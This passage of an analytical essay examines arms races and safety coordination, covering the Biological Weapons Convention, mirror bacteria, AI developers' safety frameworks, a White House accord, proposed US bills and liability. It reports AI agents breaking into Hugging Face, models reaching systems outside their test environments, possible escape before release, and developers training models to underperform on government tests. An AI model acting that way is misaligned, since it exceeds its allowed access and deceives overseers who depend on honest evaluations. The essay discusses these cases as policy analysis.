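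The opposing view is that the ban disarmed only honest countries. The Soviet Union was the worst violator but not the only one. South Africa, a member, ran a secret programme in the 1980s, as did Iraq, which had signed the Convention but not yet ratified it. Nobody punished the Soviet Union. The Convention may have made its programme more attractive, since a surprise attack works better on countries that think the weapons no longer exist.

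Both views give the treaty credit or blame for things it may not have caused. The United States gave up its biological weapons more than two years before it signed, so the treaty did not cause that decision. Most other countries may have avoided these weapons because the weapons are hard to control and less useful than they seem. A norm can still help in such cases, because a general who wants a weapon of doubtful value will find it harder to get if the government must also break a treaty and keep thousands of people quiet. The norm would be much weaker protection against a weapon expected to bring a decisive victory.

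### The attempt to add inspections

In 1995, members of the Convention began negotiating a protocol to verify compliance with it. By 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required countries to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept some randomly chosen visits, and allow investigations of suspected violations.

The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. American officials argued that it would expose companies' trade secrets and the country's biodefence research without catching cheaters. Supporters replied that even imperfect inspections would make cheating riskier and more expensive. That December, the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the member states suspended their review conference without an agreement.

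Who was right depends largely on the size of the secret programme. Suppose inspectors make 100 random visits to a country and have a 10% chance of noticing something wrong each time they visit a site in the programme. If one site in five belongs to it, as might be true of a programme like Biopreparat, they have an 87% chance of discovering it. If one site in 200 does, the chance is about 5%. The American objection was therefore much stronger for a small programme than for one on the Soviet scale. These figures also assume that the cheater declares the sites in its programme, and a government could leave the worst ones off the list.

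Negotiators have still not agreed on a replacement. A working group set up in 2022 is considering compliance and verification along with six other topics. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that the group's ninth session ended on 21 August 2026 with only a brief procedural report, while delegates kept revising a longer draft. When the tenth and last session opened in Geneva on 7 December, Guterres told delegates that the Convention still had no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The next full review conference is due in 2027.

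### Forbidding mirror bacteria before they exist

Biologists are now trying to prevent a danger that nobody has yet created, the mirror bacterium. Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life mostly uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that mirror bacteria could threaten life on Earth. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that the international scientific community has since taken up the issue. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to mirror bacteria, and natural predators might be unable to eat them. The bacteria could then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop them. The scientists asked researchers not to create the bacteria and funders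 not to pay for attempts. Some had earlier hoped to build mirror cells themselves, which makes their warning more credible.

The argument is theoretical, since nobody has a mirror bacterium to study. It could be wrong, as was the fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. But governments badly wanted the bomb, and physicists could calculate why the air would not burn. Mirror bacteria offer no comparable benefit, and their behaviour in the living world is much harder to calculate. Even a small chance that the warning is right therefore justifies not making them. Releasing them to test the warning would also be impossible to undo if they spread.

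Few people openly support creating mirror organisms. The biologist John Glass, quoted by Ireland (2026) in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, says that "pretty much everyone agrees" on this. It is harder to decide which earlier steps to forbid. Separate mirror molecules cannot reproduce and might make useful medicines, but some of the methods for making them could also bring a whole mirror organism closer. A rule that applies only to the final step would hinder science very little, but it would leave little time to stop someone who ignores it. An earlier limit would provide more warning but block more harmless work.

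There is probably still time to decide what to do about mirror life. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to create it in ten to 30 years and describes policy discussions as still emerging. In June 2026, *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reported that some scientists were pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions. In October, *Опасность зеркальной жизни?* (Kommersant, 2026) covered another appeal not to make mirror bacteria. No treaty specifically forbids them so far.

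An early ban has advantages that the 1972 Convention lacked. No army has a stockpile to protect, and no industry or large group of scientists depends on the work. A country that forgoes the work also gives up hardly any power. Even a growth maximizer has no reason to make the bacteria, because they would threaten it along with everyone else and offer no obvious way to win. The people most likely to ignore a ban would be careless or overconfident researchers and the few people who want a catastrophe.

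Careless researchers need money, equipment and colleagues, so funders and universities could stop most of them without a treaty. Norms and the threat of punishment would not deter people who want the catastrophe, so governments could stop them only by controlling the methods and materials they need. The Biological Weapons Convention would cover mirror bacteria made as a weapon, but probably not those that a laboratory made out of curiosity, because it does not restrict peaceful research.

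## How AI developers respond to less careful rivals

AI developers expect enormous rewards from systems that many of them also consider dangerous, whereas nobody stands to gain much from making mirror bacteria. Each developer can point to a rival that takes fewer precautions. Being more careful than that rival can mean slightly worse performance or months of delay, depending on the precaution.

### What precautions cost

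In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot measured how much one precaution reduced the hacking ability of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), removing material about cyberattacks from the training data lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

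Moonshot probably lost few customers by taking this precaution, because most people do not need a model that can break into computers. But it added only limited safety. The new model is still far better at hacking than the old one, and since Moonshot publishes the model for anyone to download, users can try to train the missing skills back in.

Filters can also add so little overhead that a developer would be unlikely to lose a race by using them. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested extra AI models that watch conversations with Anthropic's Claude and block help with weapons. The filters increased computing needs by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of users' requests. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that a newer version increased computing needs by only about 1%.

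A developer loses more by delaying a release when its rivals are less careful. OpenAI reported that it spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and other improvements before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. By April 2025, some testers had only days to do their work, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025). One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were found only after two months.

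Anthropic delayed the public release of a powerful class of model by about two months in 2026. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at hacking, only to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. In June it released a model of the same class to the public, with added safeguards. Ordinary product work may account for some of the delay, so two months is an upper estimate of the time added by caution.

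Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants a much longer delay. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time well.

A developer with a long enough lead could accept such delays without falling behind. The researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best models anyone can download were about three months behind the best closed ones in early December.

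| Delay | Length | Compared with a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted release of Mythos Preview | About 2 months | Two-thirds |
| OpenAI's work on GPT-4 before release | 8 months | Almost three times as long |
| Slowdown that Amodei hopes for | 12 to 24 months | Four to eight times as long |

The lead is therefore long enough for careful testing but not for the slowdown Amodei wants. The leader can also use it only once, because a follower that keeps its pace catches up when the leader has given up three months' worth of progress, however gently the leader slows down. The leading closed developers are probably closer to one another than to Moonshot, so whichever is ahead has even less time to spare.

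A developer that delays a model's release to test it can keep training the next one, so it loses sales but not necessarily its technical lead. Testing a model before its own staff may use it puts a developer at a greater disadvantage, because leading developers now rely on their newest models for research. But this earlier testing matters most for preventing loss of control, since an AI system can escape before it is released.

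The other reason is that followers may slow down when the leader does. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies of training their models on Claude's answers without permission. If the leader delays releasing its products, a follower that learns from them has less material to work with.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Several developers have reserved the right to lower their safeguards if a rival is less careful. This is matching, written into company policy.

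In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that shared its values and was about to build AI as capable as people, and to help that project instead. This amounts to very low enmity towards a careful rival. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous models, did not address careless rivals until April 2025. If another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements", the company wrote. Before doing so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It would also have to stay more careful than the other developer.

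Anthropic loosened its policy in steps. In 2023, it could imagine relaxing its limits only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic did so, it would admit how large the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

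In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to stop training more powerful models whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It separated the measures it would take regardless of its rivals from stricter ones that it recommended for the whole industry. It still promised to delay its work if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant, but a company with a short lead can't delay for long before its rivals catch up.

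Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework similarly treats some safeguards as recommendations for the industry, and the company's own use of them may depend on whether others adopt them. Meta's framework from the same month reserved the strictest measures for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so they would not apply to a model if a rival had already released an equally dangerous one.

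The argument for such clauses is that a careful company cannot remove a danger by holding back on its own. It would lose customers, money and influence to companies with weaker safeguards, and might no longer have leading models on which to do safety research. Anthropic defended its 2026 change in roughly this way, arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

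Critics can make almost the same complaint about the clauses themselves, because if every company needs only to be a little more careful than its worst rival, the worst rival sets the standard for all of them. OpenAI's conditions offer some protection, since two companies that both promise to stay more careful than the other cannot lead each other to lower their standards. But a third company that makes no such promise can lead both to lower theirs. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether a rival's safeguards were comparable, although it would profit from deciding that they were not.

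Which argument is better depends on the kind of danger, as it did in the race models. Suppose a rival releases a model that helps terrorists, creating a 2% yearly risk of a terrible attack. A second unguarded model might raise the risk only to 2.2%, because most attackers could already use the first. But if the 2% is the chance that a developer loses control of its AI, a second, equally careless developer raises the total to almost 4%. Matching is therefore much easier to defend for safeguards against misuse than for those against loss of control.

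A matching clause, in which a company announces in advance that it will copy a rival's shortcut, could in theory prevent recklessness. Companies can do this lawfully, unlike the sabotage that Hendrycks and Khoja want states to use to deter each other. In the first section's example, the growth maximizer took the shortcut only because it expected the careful side not to follow. However, all of these companies have written that they may or might lower their safeguards, not that they will, so a reckless rival can still hope that they won't.

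The clauses can also be read as an offer to adopt strict safeguards if everyone else does. A company that makes this offer should welcome a rule that requires everyone to adopt them.

### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei asked for something close to that rule on 12 September 2026. His essay begins with a dilemma that explains why people who fear AI still race to build it. He thinks building it too fast is reckless, but that not building it might leave it to authoritarian governments. Such fear can have the same effect as indifference, as in the first section's example.

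Two developments had persuaded Amodei that investing in safety was no longer enough. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And in July 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei worried that within six to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

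He had not supported a pause in 2023 because he thought nobody would have known what to do with the time. Models then could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any great extent, so researchers could not study those behaviors. By 2026, researchers could learn a great deal from the models available. This answers one common objection to slowing down, though it also means that researchers need fairly dangerous models to make them safer.

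His plan has three steps:

- Each leading developer gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and the way it trains its models.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

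Anthropic committed to the first step whether or not others did. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Fudenberg and Koh had suggested similar evaluators as a way to reveal a rival's hidden models sooner.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the access a "great idea" and promised to follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He also said that OpenAI could work on safety without waiting for new laws or an exemption from competition law. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more reserved, writing that the direction was correct but the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026).

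In October Anthropic announced that it had given such access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations. Developers can therefore copy each other's precautions as well as shortcuts. But the evaluators slowed the companies only a little. None of the leaders promised to slow down by any particular amount, and a company that did so alone would still have lost some of its lead.

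### Why a shared limit is difficult

An agreement among AI developers to limit their speed may be illegal. American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit production, and Amodei accepted that some kinds of coordination would need government support. Altman's reply was therefore only a partial answer. Companies can improve their own safety without permission, but a joint speed limit is much closer to what competition law is meant to prevent.

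Investors might also object. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published the essay. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that, in its prospectus, the company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion. Altman postponed OpenAI's share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", but OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

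Another objection is about who would set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, and he did not want the industry to police itself. A leader that calls for everyone to slow down may be sincere and still benefit, because a speed limit delays rivals trying to catch up. That is a good reason for someone other than the leader to write the limit, but it doesn't weaken the case for having one.

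Anthropic's own proposals for legislation strengthened this suspicion. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had called for binding rules modelled on those for aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block models that failed. In October, however, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could have blocked a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part.

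Agreement between countries is harder still. Amodei thought governments could most easily agree to ban narrow, obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He thought common testing before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be hardest. He argued that a country would lose little advantage by slowing from an extremely fast pace to a somewhat fast one, and compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles.

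The comparison with planes and missiles is imperfect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AI is much harder to count, and that measurements of its abilities are often wrong. A government could count a rival's missile silos by satellite, but it cannot see how quickly the rival's models are improving. A limit on computing power would be easier to check, though developers could still speed up by finding better methods.

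Rendall and colleagues nevertheless want the United States to try to cooperate, because China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Moonshot's decision to weaken its own model's hacking skills is a small piece of evidence for this, since a company that cared only about winning would have kept them. The models in *Racing to Ruin* also suggest that a careful competitor should test whether its rival will stop, even if it thinks the rival is fairly unlikely to do so.

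President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety despite progress at a summit with its leader, Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Without China's cooperation, the United States could limit the speed of its AI development only for as long as it stayed ahead.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

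*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up. Each company would monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. An internal team would check that this monitoring worked, an outside auditor would check it again, and independent board members would oversee everyone involved. The companies would also meet regularly to develop standards.

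None of this is legally required. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and wanted the companies to police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility.

In early December, the companies agreed on dates with a government task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), by 31 December each company will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to hold the first meeting of the independent board committee by the same date.

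The accord is useful mainly because it could reveal carelessness. A developer that knows outside auditors will examine its controls has some reason to improve them, and its rivals have less reason to assume it is careless. The audits would help most if the auditors published their findings. Otherwise, a company can report a failed control to its own board and keep using the model.

The accord is much weaker as a remedy for the race. It sets no limit on speed, so it does not slow the race, as Gan found. It also binds only those who chose to sign. Several signatories had called for more caution two weeks earlier, while Moonshot and the other Chinese developers did not sign. A voluntary agreement among the most willing developers can still create good habits, but those that stay out, or sign and cheat, gain the advantage of recklessness.

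Many campaigners had wanted more from the start. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and consumer and AI safety organizations argued that voluntary openness reaches only as far as companies allow, and asked for compulsory audits and government standards. Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator, liked the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but wanted the law to require them everywhere, as he wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*.

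### What the government can already force

The government had shown in June that it could stop a release within days. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Also in June, Trump had signed an executive order that called for a voluntary review of the most capable models up to 30 days before release and disclaimed any intention to require licences. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the result is nevertheless a licensing system in practice.

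Nineteen days is about a fifth of a three-month lead, so the direct harm to Anthropic was modest. The greater problem is that the order applied to only one company. Unlike a rule that covers every developer, such an order sends the company's customers to its rivals. If companies expect officials to act mainly against those that report dangerous abilities, they also have a reason to look less hard for such abilities.

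Such power can also be abused. Anthropic had political enemies in the administration, and in his June essay Amodei had asked for safeguards against political favouritism in decisions to block models. The June action does not show that politics decided the outcome, but clear, published criteria would make it easier to judge whether it did.

In August, leading companies agreed to a voluntary framework for government review, but the administration chose not to publish its criteria. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the public would not see the framework, which displeased smaller developers. According to The Information, officials were still refusing to release information about it in November. Some secrecy about how to test for weapons skills is reasonable, but developers can hardly trust that a rule binds their rivals if they cannot read it, and a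 company outside the talks cannot know what it would have to do.

### Bills that would bind every developer

Congress began with narrower ideas. In July, House members proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. The same day, other members introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act. It called for audits and incident reports, with requirements that increased with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its sponsors wanted uniform national standards instead of different rules in each state.

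*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three broader proposals that had appeared by December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Trahan | Schiff | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
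| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Control over release | Government can block dangerous models | Government must approve each advanced model | Models must meet government standards |
| Limit on speed | No | No | Government could impose one |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one that addresses the race directly. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office published an outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and a full draft followed two weeks later. The Act would let the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, make companies limit how quickly their models' abilities grow, or what goes into developing them. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think it could use this power to ban fully automated AI research.

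A limit on inputs such as computing power would be the easiest to enforce. As with the 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, outsiders could recognise a violation, and they would not need to judge what a model might do. However, the limit would not account for improvements in software. A limit on abilities would address the danger more directly, but developers would have an incentive to train models to score badly on the government's tests.

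Requiring a licence for each release would not slow the race in the same way, because a developer could keep improving a model privately while waiting for approval. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models before companies use them internally as well as before public release. Testing before internal use matters more if AI systems are already helping to build their successors.

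The draft's greatest weakness is that most of its measures would start only 18 months after it passed, although the government could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous work almost at once. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the delayed measures would begin in July 2028. Amodei warned of agents that could take over much of the internet sometime between March and September 2027. In Gan's model, racing developers also take 18 months to pass through the whole takeoff period.

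A shorter wait would also have drawbacks, since the government would have to hire evaluators and decide what to measure. As a compromise, the government could start with a simple limit on computing power and replace it when better tests exist. American law cannot directly limit training in China. It could keep unsafe foreign models out of American products, but people could still download them from elsewhere. A strict American limit would therefore need either Chinese cooperation or better protection against theft and copying, so that slowing the leaders also slowed their followers.

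### Making a developer pay for a near miss

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. The state argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

Whether the attack was foreseeable may depend on what OpenAI's managers knew. Basu cites a New York Times report that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems. If the court accepts that account, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. But a general warning about security is weaker evidence than a warning about this particular kind of failure, and the court has not yet ruled.

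Unlike a testing rule that costs every company the same, liability costs careless developers more than careful ones, provided that courts can tell them apart, and so reduces the advantage of recklessness. As with the banks, though, it does not deter developers from risking a catastrophe that nobody could pay for or survive.

A lawsuit over a near miss comes early enough to change a developer's behaviour before a disaster, but the penalty would have to be far larger than the damage done. Suppose a careless practice carries a 1% chance each year of a disaster costing $10 trillion, and a 50% chance of a near miss that does $10 million of damage. The expected cost of the disaster is $100 billion a year, but a developer that pays only for the damage from near misses can expect to pay $5 million. To make its expected payments match the whole risk, courts would have to charge about $200 billion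 for each near miss.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award extra damages in cases that reveal a risk too large to insure. Courts would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has not happened, and they might reasonably refuse to bankrupt a company over such an estimate. But a much smaller penalty could still make some precautions worthwhile. For example, a company facing a fine in the billions would readily use filters that need 1% more computing power.

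The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Depending on the final wording, victims might no longer have to prove that an accident was foreseeable. That would remove managers' incentive to avoid hearing warnings, because ignorance would no longer be a defence.

Heavy penalties could encourage companies to hide their accidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed incidents in 2026 in which their models reached systems outside their test environments, and researchers and officials learned from those reports. A company that expects a lawsuit after every disclosure will be tempted to say less. Courts could reduce this temptation by penalizing concealed incidents much more heavily than promptly reported ones. They would then need someone inside the company who could discover concealed incidents, such as the evaluators that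 Anthropic and OpenAI have already let in.
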